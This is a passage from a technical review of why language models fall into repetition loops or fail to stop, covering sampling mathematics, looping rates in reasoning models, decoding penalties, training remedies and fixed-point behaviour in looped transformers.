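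A state can be large without harming the model. After training with state passing, the norm of the 130-million-parameter model's state was higher than before at almost every position, but it changed little beyond the training length. This is hard to explain if the size of the state causes the harm. However, the training also made predictions depend less on distant tokens, so the model may have learned to forget in the way Chen and colleagues describe.

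The two studies disagree more clearly about how much training is needed. Chen and colleagues also carried states over, by default across 12 consecutive sequences, and still found that large states required long training texts. They required acceptable predictions up to a million tokens, a much stricter criterion than that of Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, who tested the official models up to 128,000. A slow head can pass at 128,000 tokens and fail at a million. In the example with a constant token, its state would grow more than sixfold between the two lengths.

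### Newer recurrent and hybrid models

*Mamba-3* compares models with 1.5 billion parameters, all trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. The models had to retrieve a piece of information from texts of 4,096 tokens. The hybrid models among them have one attention layer for every five recurrent layers.

| Model | Accuracy on the first task | Accuracy on the second task |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0% | 0% |
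| Mamba-2 | 62% | 12% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 100% | 50% |
| Mamba-3 | 88% | 51% |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 3% | 0% |
| Mamba-3 hybrid | 36% | 9% |
| Mamba-3 hybrid with an extra normalisation step | 100% | 96% |

Mamba-3 does much better than Mamba-2 at twice the training length, but it still loses accuracy. Adding attention makes both models worse at this length, although the hybrids are almost perfect at 2,048 tokens. The extra normalisation, which rescales a layer's output before the rest of the network uses it, nearly solves the problem on these two tasks. This suggests that part of the failure comes from how the network reads a state of unfamiliar size. But the test measures only the answers, so it doesn't show whether the recurrent state or the attention layers caused the errors.

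All these models read text they had not generated and then gave a short answer. In a long generation, the model's own tokens determine which states it reaches, and a loop can push the state in the same direction thousands of times. State passing could cover this case if some training sequences started from states the model had reached while generating, including states from the middle of a loop. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu saw such loops when they fine-tuned models to find the passkey. Some models kept repeating the five digits, so the researchers added a full stop after the number in the training data.

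## Random sampling, escape from loops and failure to stop

Under greedy decoding, a model whose state has settled on a cycle repeats itself until something outside the loop stops it. Random sampling occasionally picks a token that breaks the pattern, so generation can leave the cycle, but this may take a long time.

### How long a sampled loop lasts

If the model leaves a loop with probability ε on each pass through the repeated sentence, it is still in the loop after n passes with probability (1 − ε)^n, and it stays for 1/ε passes on average. If the sentence has ten tokens and the model samples each with a probability of 99%, it completes a pass with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%, and stays for about 10 passes on average. At 99.9% per token, it stays for about 100.

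The temperature T has a large effect because the program divides the logits by it before applying the softmax. Suppose the loop has one weak point, where the repeated token leads a single rival by a logit margin of m. Then

1/ε = 1 + e^(m/T)

For a margin of 3, the mean stay is 21 passes at T = 1, 404 at T = 0.5 and about 3.3 million at T = 0.2.

An unusual token does not always end the loop. The one-number model with swapped tokens emits 1 when h is at least 0.5 and settles at h = 1. If random sampling then produces a single 0, the state falls to 0.5, which is still in the same basin. A second consecutive 0 takes it to 0.25, and from there it would normally go to the other fixed point. The original model has only one cycle, so it eventually returns to that cycle after any unusual token. In a larger recurrent model, a head with slow decay would still hold most of the repeated text after one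 different token, which could return generation to the loop. So ε should count only those departures from the repeated text that take the state out of the basin.

### When each repetition makes the next more likely

The exit probability can also change from pass to pass. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) fed a 750-million-parameter transformer the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and measured the probability of each token. More than 90% of a sentence's tokens were more probable the second time it appeared than the first, even when the sentence consisted of random words. The probabilities kept rising with more repetitions, then levelled off. They call this the self-reinforcement effect. It was stronger for sentences to which the model assigned a high probability at first, including most of those it generates under greedy decoding.

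If the exit probability shrinks fast enough, the loop may never end. Suppose it is 0.1 on the first pass and halves each time, to 0.05, 0.025 and so on. The chance of never leaving is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

Almost all of the remaining 19% of runs leave within the first seven passes. A run can stay forever if the exit probabilities are all below 1 and have a finite sum, which is 0.2 in this example. If the sum is infinite, as it is when the exit probability on pass k is 0.1/k, every run leaves eventually. With 0.1/k, however, 47% of runs are still in the loop after 1,000 passes, and the mean stay is infinite.

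The exit probability can keep halving only if the repeated tokens' lead over their rivals grows by about 0.69 logits per pass without limit. This is impossible if the vector from which the model computes its logits has a bounded length. The exit probability then has a floor, which fits the levelling off that Xu and colleagues observed. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), which studies models with parts removed, likewise found that the probabilities of repeated tokens soon approach their maximum. The floor can still be very low. If the halving stops at 0.001, 81% of runs are still in the loop after the first seven passes, and these stay for another 1,000 passes on average. With an ordinary length limit, a user could not distinguish this from an endless loop.

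In a recurrent model whose update contracts, the state approaches a fixed cycle as the text repeats, so the probability of leaving the loop on each repetition approaches a constant. If the model samples from its whole vocabulary, this constant is positive and the loop eventually ends. Loops also eventually end in a transformer with a bounded context that samples this way. Pakniyat shows that the transformer's sampled text follows a Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities, and since every token has a nonzero probability, any full context window can eventually be followed by any other.

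### Why truncated sampling may never stop

Programs often exclude improbable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and every token in a loop has a probability above 0.9, nucleus sampling keeps only the repeated token at each step. The probability of leaving the loop is then zero, even though the program nominally samples at random.

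Truncation can also exclude the end token, the special token a model uses to end its text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, call a model consistent if it gives endless text a total probability of zero. They prove that a model with a bounded state is consistent. If h_t is bounded, so are the logits, and the end token always has a probability of at least ξ > 0. The chance that the text is still going after t tokens is then at most (1 − ξ)^t, which tends to zero. Plain tanh networks and LSTMs meet this condition, as do transformers that normalise their hidden vectors. However, ξ can be tiny. It is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ if all logits lie between −10 and 10 and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

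Their main theorem is that a consistent model can still produce endless text under truncated decoding. They prove this by constructing a tanh network in which part of the state stays positive. The readout gives this part positive weights for ordinary tokens and negative weights for the end token, so the end token always ranks last. Sampling from the full vocabulary still picks it eventually, but a method that excludes at least the lowest-ranked token never stops. The theorem covers greedy decoding, top-k sampling, nucleus sampling and beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts and extends them in parallel.

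This network has specially chosen weights. To see whether ordinary training leads to the same problem, Welleck and colleagues trained plain networks and LSTMs on sentences from Wikipedia, with ten initialisations of each. The models had to complete sentences from their first ten tokens. The table gives the share of completions that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence.

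| Decoding method | Plain network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy | 12.35% | 1.53% |
| Beam search with 2 partial texts | 1.38% | 0.07% |
| Beam search with 4 partial texts | 0.25% | 0.00% |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Nucleus with threshold 0.2 | 0.06% | 0.13% |

These are direct measurements of recurrent models in a closed loop. Choosing at random between just two tokens almost eliminated the failures. The greedy rates varied considerably between initialisations, with standard deviations of 5.2 and 1.4 percentage points. They are much lower than the 100% that Vakilipourtakalou and Mou found, but those runs continued for thousands of words, whereas most of these sentences ended before a loop could affect them. The smallest GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, failed to stop within 500 tokens in 37.9% of cases.

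### Making a model stop

Keeping the end token among the candidates at every step of top-k or nucleus sampling restores the guarantee that holds for full sampling, because the token's probability is then at least as high as in the full distribution.

Greedy decoding needs a different remedy, because the end token must at some point become the most probable one. Welleck and colleagues proposed a self-terminating model, which computes the probability of ending as

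p_t = 1 − σ_0 σ_1 … σ_t

Each factor σ depends on the state at that step but cannot exceed 1 − c, where c is a small constant. The product therefore shrinks towards zero and p_t rises towards 1. Once p_t exceeds one half, greedy decoding must choose the end token. This happens after at most about 0.69/c tokens, which is 69 for c = 0.01, 693 for c = 0.001 and 6,931 for c = 0.0001. In the experiment, which had a limit of 1,500 tokens, the larger two values prevented all failures and the smallest allowed some, as we would expect from these bounds.

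The guarantee makes predictions worse. The LSTM's perplexity rose from 178 to 186 with c = 0.001 and to 220 with c = 0.01. In GPT-2, the change eliminated non-termination but raised perplexity from 20.9 to 27.3. The model can still repeat itself until it stops. A reasoning model that needs 30,000 tokens for a hard problem would require a c of about 0.00002, which would let a loop run for just as long. *A Nonmonotonic Self-Terminating Language Model* relaxes the method so that the probability of ending need not rise at every step.

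### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before answering, which gives them more opportunities to enter a loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. They generated 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per response. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

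| Model | Share of looping responses at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

The strict criterion excludes much harmless repetition. When Pipis and colleagues required only ten appearances of a ten-token sequence, QwQ-32B's measured looping rate rose from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the additional cases they inspected were harmless, such as a formula the model used repeatedly.

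Looping became rarer as the temperature rose, and larger models in the same family looped less. The two OpenThinker3 models were distilled from QwQ-32B, meaning that they were trained on text it had written. The smaller one looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for its teacher. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues identify errors in learning as a key cause of looping.

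Harder problems also led to more loops, except in the Phi-4 models. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of its responses to easy ones. The Phi-4 models often found the answer and then kept generating statements that they would now write it in plain text, so they could also loop after solving a problem. This is closer to the failure to stop that Welleck and colleagues studied than to a failure of reasoning.

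*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation. It compared models from many families on 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logic puzzles. Within the distilled Qwen family, however, the looping rate fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion, which agrees with Pipis and colleagues. In the separate Qwen3 family, the rate stayed between 27% and 31% from 8 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models seem to loop less in some families, but differences in training can easily outweigh the effect of size.

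### When the next step is hard to learn

In one problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to pair up twelve letters and sort the pairs. It started well but ended up repeating that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text off where the final loop began and had both the model and its teacher continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's contained an insight needed for the solution.

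Pipis and colleagues explain such loops with a simple proposition. Suppose there are n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. The training data take this step with probability 1 − p and an easy step, such as restating a fact, with probability p. A learner that cannot distinguish the situations minimises

−p ln q_0 − ((1 − p)/n)(ln q_1 + … + ln q_n)

where q_0 is its probability for the easy step and q_1 to q_n are its probabilities for the others. The minimum is at q_0 = p and q_i = (1 − p)/n. The learner therefore keeps the easy step at its full probability but divides the rest among n candidates. Even if the data usually make progress, greedy decoding chooses the easy step whenever p is greater than (1 − p)/n. If the easy step returns to a similar situation, the model loops.

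To test this, they trained transformers with about 85 million parameters to walk through small graphs. In each graph, a start node leads to a root, where five paths branch out, and one of them ends at the goal. The model reads a shuffled list of the connections, the start and the goal, then generates a walk. In the training walks, each step moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Choosing the way forward is difficult only at the root, because every other node has a single way forward.

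A learner that cannot identify the right path gives each of the five branches a probability of 0.14 and the jump back 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore alternates between start and root forever. Raising the temperature changes how often the learner leaves the root, but the five branches remain equally likely:

| Temperature | Chance of jumping back from the root | Mean visits to the root before leaving it for a branch | Chance that this branch is the right one |
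|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | never leaves | – |
| 0.2 | 90% | 10 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 1.9 | 20% |
| 1 | 30% | 1.4 | 20% |

The trained transformers behaved similarly. At temperature 0 they often alternated between start and root, and only 5.5% of their walks reached the goal. At higher temperatures the loops largely disappeared, but accuracy rose only to about 20%, the rate expected from guessing. On graphs with shorter paths, where the right branch was easier to learn, they almost never looped at any temperature.

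Accuracy improved when the training walks sometimes tried a wrong branch and came back, because the model then learned to explore. At temperature 1, the model succeeded in 72% of cases, but its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Temperature gets the model out of the loop but provides no information about which branch is right, so the model has to find the answer by trial and error. Likewise, OpenThinker3's responses remained much longer than its teacher's at high temperatures, even though they rarely looped.

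Pipis and colleagues retrained these small models after learning of an error in how their training code handled padding. Retraining changed some results but not their main conclusions.

### Repeating the same mistake

Some loops involve real attempts at progress. In a problem about divisibility by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times.

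Pipis and colleagues reproduced this pattern by training a transformer on walks in which a branch is picked at random, followed to the end and, if it is wrong, abandoned for a return to the start. The correct prediction is not hard to learn, since each branch should have a probability of 0.2. The transformer came close to these values, but its small errors persisted. Between consecutive visits to the start, its top-ranked branch stayed the same 80% of the time and its second-ranked branch 60% of the time. Greedy decoding had never selected the second-ranked branch, so the persistence does not come only from the model copying its earlier decisions.

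Under greedy decoding, the model returned to its most visited branch often, averaging 11.8 visits, and only 44% of the walks reached the goal. At positive temperatures, accuracy rose to about 99%. At temperature 1, the walks were about as long as the teacher's (29.6 steps against 29.9), because small differences in probability have little effect when the model samples. How much raising the temperature helps therefore depends on the size of the learning errors.

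The two problems can also occur together. In a graph with ten branches, the training walks took the right branch with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong branches with probability 0.125. Once the student has tried one of those four, it can recognise that branch and correctly give it 0.125. If it cannot tell the other nine apart, it gives each of them only 0.875/9, or about 0.097, so the branch that has just failed is the most probable choice.

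### A few looping examples in the training data

Real reasoning models become more confident as they repeat themselves. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this effect by training a model on walks, one in 1,000 of which went back and forth endlessly between the start and the root. During a loop, the model's probability of jumping back rose towards 1. It stayed roughly constant in an otherwise identical model trained without such walks.

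An ideal predictor would also become more confident. A trip from the start to the root and back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in an ordinary walk and is certain in a looping walk, so each round trip multiplies the odds that the walk is looping by about 4.8. The probability that it is looping rises from 0.1% initially to 71% after five round trips and 99.98% after ten. From then on, the exit probability shrinks by a factor of about 4.8 per round trip, faster than the halving in the earlier example. Self-reinforcement can therefore be a sensible inference from training data in which text that has repeated several times usually continues to repeat.

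### What carries over to a recurrent state

The proposition about hard steps applies to any model, with or without attention, that learns by maximising the probability of its training data and cannot distinguish certain situations. Recurrent models may be more vulnerable, because their fixed-size state can lose the details that would distinguish those situations. It is less clear whether recurrent models also repeatedly make the same small errors, a tendency that Pipis and colleagues describe in transformers.

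Self-reinforcement could differ more between transformers and purely recurrent models. In a transformer, each repetition adds another copy of the sentence to the cache, and attention can use these copies to predict the next one. Duan and colleagues found that in a loop, attention goes mostly to the beginning of the text and the most recent tokens, so recent repetition leads to more repetition. *LoopGuard* (2026) tries to break such loops by changing the cache during generation. In a purely recurrent model, earlier repetitions can affect the output only through the state.

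How strongly they do so should depend on the update. A repeated token cannot accumulate in a Gated DeltaNet layer, so the layer's state holds little information about how often the text has repeated. The slowest Mamba-2 heads, however, would add the repetitions up. One could measure the difference by feeding repeated sentences to both kinds of model, as Xu and colleagues did with a transformer.

Hybrid models do loop, but the available measurements don't separate the effect of their attention layers from that of their other layers. *One Byte, One Token* (2026), which adapts a 27-billion-parameter hybrid model to work with bytes, reports that 46% of the base model's answers repeated some sequence of eight tokens. Only 4% to 6% contained loops or repeated whole sentences. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* describes a small reasoning model that looped on 15.7% of test prompts partway through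 its training. The model has six attention blocks and ten convolution blocks. The convolution blocks combine a fixed number of recent inputs instead of carrying a long-lived state, so the model is weaker evidence about recurrence than a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers, such as Qwen3.5, would be.

### Training data, self-reinforcement or learning errors?

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argue that the main cause is repetition in the training data. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by the share of word pairs that had already occurred in the same text, split each dataset into six parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold. Fine-tuning Llama 2 gave a similar result. In its output, 15% of word pairs were repeats after fine-tuning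 on instruction data with 5.5% repeats, and 54% were repeats after fine-tuning on Wikipedia-based data with 10.3%.

They also prevented attention from using some of the repeated phrases during training, which substantially reduced repetition in the output. This is good evidence that learning from repeated phrases matters. But it also makes it harder for the network to learn to copy, so the result fits the self-reinforcement account too. Li and colleagues argue that remedies inspired by other accounts work because they penalise repetition in the data.

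Training data cannot be the whole explanation. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared models trained on the same collection of texts, the Pile. Each model started from 96 different pairs of random tokens and repeatedly predicted the most probable next token from only the latest two. With Pythia-160m, a transformer, 43% of the starts ended with one token repeating forever. None did with Mamba-130m or a similar-sized RWKV model. With GPT-Neo-125m, another transformer, only 5% of the starts ended this way, so the difference is not simply between recurrent models and transformers.

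Pythia and RWKV reached the newline token about equally often, but only Pythia kept repeating it. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the data determine which token a model reaches, while something in the network determines whether the model keeps repeating it. The test is weak evidence about ordinary generation because the model sees only two tokens at a time. When the window grew to 16 tokens, these fixed points disappeared in four of the six models tested. The test also discards the recurrent state of Mamba and RWKV at every step, so it shows how they respond to short fragments rather than how their states evolve.

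Repetition in the data alone also cannot easily explain why QwQ-32B's students looped much more than it did, since they learned from its text, which seldom looped. This supports the learning-error account, at least for how loops begin. Self-reinforcement better explains why loops last, and the experiment with one looping walk in 1,000 shows that a small amount of training data can create self-reinforcement. These accounts are therefore largely compatible. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) likewise argues that distinct mechanisms sustain repetition in language models.

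### Penalties during generation

The quickest remedies change the logits during generation. A repetition penalty divides a token's logit by a constant if the token has already appeared and its logit is positive. Liquid AI recommends a constant of 1.05 for its small reasoning model, at a temperature of 0.05. This lowers a logit of 20 to 19.05, so any unused token with a logit between 19.05 and 20 becomes more likely than the repeated one. A presence penalty subtracts a constant instead. Qwen used a presence penalty of 1.5 when testing Qwen3.5-2B on video tasks, even though the temperature was 1.

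Both penalties act only once per token, however often it appears. After one pass through a loop, all its tokens have been penalized and later passes add no further penalty, so a loop with large enough margins can continue. A frequency penalty, which subtracts more each time a token appears, eventually breaks any loop in which an unused rival token stays within a fixed margin. At 0.1 per appearance, a margin of 3 lasts about 30 passes. But a frequency penalty also suppresses common words that the text needs. In *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, Liquid AI calls the repetition penalty a band-aid that can degrade performance. *LZ Penalty* (2025) proposes a penalty based on information theory and documents a loop in Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading commercial model at the time.

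A stricter method bans any token that would complete a four-token sequence already in the text. In *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026), this removed all measured loops from the output of several models, including the smallest GPT-2. The researchers defined a loop as an eight-token sequence that occurs at least three times, which the ban makes impossible. Perplexity was no worse when they compared texts of equal variety. The ban also prevents a model from repeating a line of code or a long name, but not from restating the same idea in different words.

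### Training models not to loop

If learning errors cause the loops, the training text should make the right step easier to learn. Pipis and colleagues suggest adding brief hints where the student has difficulty. For repeated mistakes, they changed the training walks to make branches already tried less likely. Lowering the probability of those branches by 0.1 was enough to eliminate repeated visits under greedy decoding and raise accuracy from 44% to 100%.

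Xu and colleagues instead targeted self-reinforcement. Their method, DITTO, trains the model on artificially repeated sentences and penalises it unless each token's probability falls by a fixed factor from one repetition to the next. The model also continues to train on ordinary text, where names and set phrases legitimately recur. DITTO reduced repetition without making predictions worse.

Developers can also train a model against loops it has produced. Liquid AI generated six answers to each prompt and used preference training, in which the model learns to favour one answer over another. If any of the six looped, Liquid AI used a looping answer as the bad example. This cut the loop rate from 15.0% to 4.3%. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for repeated phrases then cut it to 0.36%.

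Such training can damage other abilities. In *One Byte, One Token*, preference training alone reduced the share of faulty answers, including repetitive ones and those that hit the length limit, from 11.9% to 7.7%. Adding a fine-tuning stage and a second round of preference training reduced it to 0.2%. However, preference training lowered accuracy on 300 school maths problems from 97.7% to 80.7%. With fine-tuning beforehand, accuracy fell only to 92.7%. The good and bad examples should differ only in whether they repeat, because the model will also learn any systematic difference in length or language. For loops in long contexts, fine-tuning on 200 clean examples reduced the loop rate on a Chinese task from 20% to zero, while preference training with 169 or 218 pairs did not work.

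## Models that iterate a state before each token

The loops described so far run from one token or call to the next. The state inside a looped model can also settle, cycle or drift over repeated passes through the layers before the model emits a token.

### One loop inside another

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn-0125, a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters. Two entry layers turn the text into vectors e, one for each token. A shared block of four layers then updates a state s, which also has one vector per token, and does this r times with the same weights. Two exit layers turn the final state into probabilities for the next token:

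e = P(text)

s_0 = random numbers

s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}) for i = 1, …, r

probabilities = C(s_r)

The block receives e again at every pass, which researchers call input injection. With 32 passes, the computation runs through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, but the model stores weights for only eight. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of passes at random during training, averaging about 32, so that users could choose the number later. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model solved none with one pass. With 32 passes it solved 35% or 42%, depending on how strictly the scoring program read the answers.

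For each new token, the inner loop starts again from new random numbers. The text is one token longer, so e has changed, which changes the map s → R(e, s) and its fixed points. All r passes together are part of a single update of the closed loop.

Whether the state settles or cycles across the passes before a token is no evidence of whether the text repeats. Suppose each pass computes s → 0.5s + 0.5e, where s is the state and e is a number that depends on the text. After ten passes, only 0.1% of the initial distance between s and e remains, whatever the text. The model could be writing a poem or repeating one word, since that depends on how e changes when a token is added. If instead each pass turns s into −s and the exit layers use only the size of s, the state never settles, but the probabilities are the same after every pass.

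Between tokens, a looped transformer keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens but normally discards s. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each inner loop from the final state of the previous token, which saved one or two passes on average. This makes s formally a recurrent state, but s carries little information between tokens if the loop's final state barely depends on its starting state. If each pass halves the influence of the starting state, 32 passes reduce it to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size. The random start used by default then also has hardly any effect on greedy decoding.

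### Settling, circling and drifting

Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn for 128 passes, took the last state as an approximate limit and measured the distance to it at each earlier pass. For many tokens the state settled, though at different speeds. In one question, it settled especially slowly on the most important words, and it behaved differently across three identical dots in a row.

For some tokens, the state did not settle. In a maths problem that begins with Claire making a 3-egg omelette, the state of the token "3" circled in all six of the directions that Geiping and colleagues plotted. They call this motion an orbit, although in dynamical systems every sequence of states is an orbit. They often saw the same motion on words such as "makes" and "thinks". On the word "wrong" in another prompt, the state kept drifting in one direction, a pattern they call a slider.

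The same patterns appeared from different random starts, so they are a property of the map for that text. This circling need not have an exact period. If each step turns the state by an irrational fraction of a full turn, the state never returns to exactly the same place, and its successive positions fill a closed curve. A test for exact repetition would not detect this motion.

Geiping and colleagues suggest that a circling state may help with arithmetic, as periodic patterns do in some ordinary transformers, and that a drifting state (a "slider") could be used to count the passes. These are guesses based on plots of a few tokens. A drift over 128 passes could also be a slow approach to a fixed point.

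In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) measured how often Huginn's states fail to settle. They ran the model for 128 passes on the GSM8K test questions and classified every token.

| Text before each question | Tokens that did not settle | Questions with at least one such token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.76% |
| Short instruction about mathematics | 0.01% | 0.45% |
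| Long description of the assistant's character | 0.14% | 2.81% |
| Padding of the same length | 0.05% | 0.83% |

Geiping and colleagues used the long description as the prompt for their plots of circling, so those plots came from a setting in which circling is unusually common. This prompt had a stronger effect than padding of the same length, so prompt length cannot be the only cause.

These percentages count a token as settled if its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the final state in 90% of the passes. This definition is generous because it allows an angle of up to 18 degrees, so a state that kept circling within that range would also count. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting plots, and they warn that the exact values depend on this choice. Large and persistent circling was rare at every setting they tried.

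### A separate fixed point for each layer

The shared block consists of several layers, so the state has a different value after each of them. Suppose a block has two layers, the first computing x → 0.5x + 1 and the second x → 0.5x. One full pass gives x → 0.25x + 0.5, and the state settles at 2/3 over repeated passes. From there, the first layer raises the state to 4/3 and the second brings it back to 2/3. Each layer's output has its own fixed point, and the state moves between them in every pass.

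Blayney and colleagues prove that this always happens when a looped block settles. If a full pass leaves X unchanged, then applying the first layer to X gives a state that a full pass starting at the second layer also leaves unchanged, and so on around the block. They call the result a cyclic fixed point. The state appears to cycle when recorded after every layer, even though it is an ordinary fixed point when recorded once per pass. This motion comes from the order of the layers, so it isn't evidence that the model's computation is still going on.

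They tested this on 256 GSM8K problems with four models, again comparing each state with the one after 128 passes. Retrofitted Llama is an ordinary Llama model that other researchers converted into a looped one.

| Model | Entry, shared and exit layers | Usual number of passes in training | Input injection | Behaviour over 128 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | Yes | Settles |
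| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Yes | Settles |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | Yes | Settles |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No | Keeps drifting |

Blayney and colleagues prove that a layer's attention pattern changes from one pass to the next by at most a constant times the change in the layer's input. Once the state settles, each layer therefore attends to the same tokens in every pass.

Ouro's steps from one pass to the next also became small, even though its state never reached a fixed point. This is possible because steps can shrink towards zero while their total length grows without limit, as with steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A program that stops as soon as one step is short could therefore stop while the state is still drifting.

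### Why the input has to return at every pass

Without input injection, the model iterates the same map for every text, and only the starting state differs. For example, the update s → 0.5s converges to 0 for every text, so its limit carries no information about the text. With injection, the update becomes s → 0.5s + e, where e is the injected input. It converges to 2e, so the fixed point varies smoothly with the input.

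Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proves a general version of this. For almost all weights, the fixed points of a smooth looped network without injection are isolated, and there are only finitely many if the state is bounded. The input can affect the final state only by determining which basin of attraction the state is in. This dependence is hard to learn, because a small change to the input leaves the state in the same basin. If the state converges to an attracting fixed point, the derivative of the final state with respect to the input shrinks exponentially with the number of passes, so there is almost no gradient to train on.

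A finite number of fixed points can still be very large, so the theorem doesn't rule out useful networks without injection. Labovich trained small looped transformers on chess problems, sudoku and running sums of bits. Networks without injection had some success on chess and sudoku, where the training and test problems are the same size. On running sums, where they trained on 32-bit strings and were tested on 512-bit strings, they all scored 0%. Longer strings need a larger state with different fixed points, so the basins a network learns at one length help little at another.

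Blayney and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by testing 12-layer blocks with random weights and different forms of normalisation. None of the designs was stable without injection. Adding injection stabilised most of them, but not the one with Ouro's normalisation. In one design without injection, the state grew without limit while its cosine similarity to later states stayed high, so a plot of angles alone would have looked like convergence.

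For models that don't normalise the state between layers, they write one pass as

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + N(x_t, e)

A determines how much of the old state carries over directly, B adds the input, and N is the contribution of the layers. Without injection, A is the identity matrix, whose spectral radius is 1. With injection, A starts as a random matrix, whose spectral radius is about 0.82 in a large model under the common Xavier initialisation. After training, the spectral radius was 0.48 in retrofitted Llama, and 0.45 and 0.52 in two other retrofitted models. The corresponding matrix in Huginn has a spectral radius of 0.24, but Huginn normalises its state at every layer, so the equation does not strictly apply to it.

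These values describe only A, while the full Jacobian also includes the derivative of N. For example, x → 0.48x + tanh(2x) has a carry-over of 0.48, but its fixed point at 0 is unstable because the derivative there is 2.48. Conversely, x → x − 0.5(x − e) has a carry-over of 1 and still converges to e. A spectral radius of A below 1 therefore makes stability more likely, but is neither sufficient nor necessary for it.

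The sources disagree about how much normalisation helps. Labovich finds that normalising the state after each pass, combined with input injection, reliably gives stable fixed points that depend on the input and are easy to train. Geiping and colleagues also needed to normalise the state to train Huginn. An early model trained without normalisation ignored the incoming state, so 32 passes predicted text no better than one. But the states of retrofitted Llama and Parcae settle without being normalised between passes, and Blayney and colleagues suspect that normalising the state too often suppresses useful activity. The evidence for input injection is therefore stronger than the evidence for normalisation.

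### Running past the trained number of passes

An unstable loop causes little trouble if the model runs for the number of passes used in training, and Ouro works well with four. Blayney and colleagues found that with more passes, Ouro's layers gradually changed how widely they spread their attention over the text, while those of retrofitted Llama kept behaving the same way. This is consistent with earlier tests by the models' developers, in which extra passes made Ouro's answers worse but left Huginn's as good or better.

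Ouro and Huginn differ in many respects, so Blayney and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model in which a single number ρ replaced the matrix A. They used 8 passes on average and at most 16 in training, then ran the models for up to 128. The size of the state and the perplexity stayed stable with ρ = 0.25, but with ρ = 1 the state kept growing and the perplexity rose when the number of passes exceeded the trained range.

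If every pass added the same vector b, the state with ρ = 0.25 would settle at about 1.33b within a few passes. With ρ = 1, it would reach 16b after 16 passes and 128b after 128, far outside the exit layers' training range. The slow heads of Mamba-2 have the same problem when a text exceeds the training length, but they sum over tokens instead of passes.

Settling protects a model from this damage, but once the state stops changing, the answer stops changing too, whether it is right or wrong. Extra passes can therefore help only with problems on which the state has not yet settled.

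### Two ways to lose a fixed point

The time a state takes to settle depends on how close its map is to a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of its fixed points. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) trained small looped networks to decide whether a signal h was positive or negative. In some trials the signal disappeared halfway through, so the networks had to remember their decision. All 15 networks in the main experiment reached 100% accuracy.

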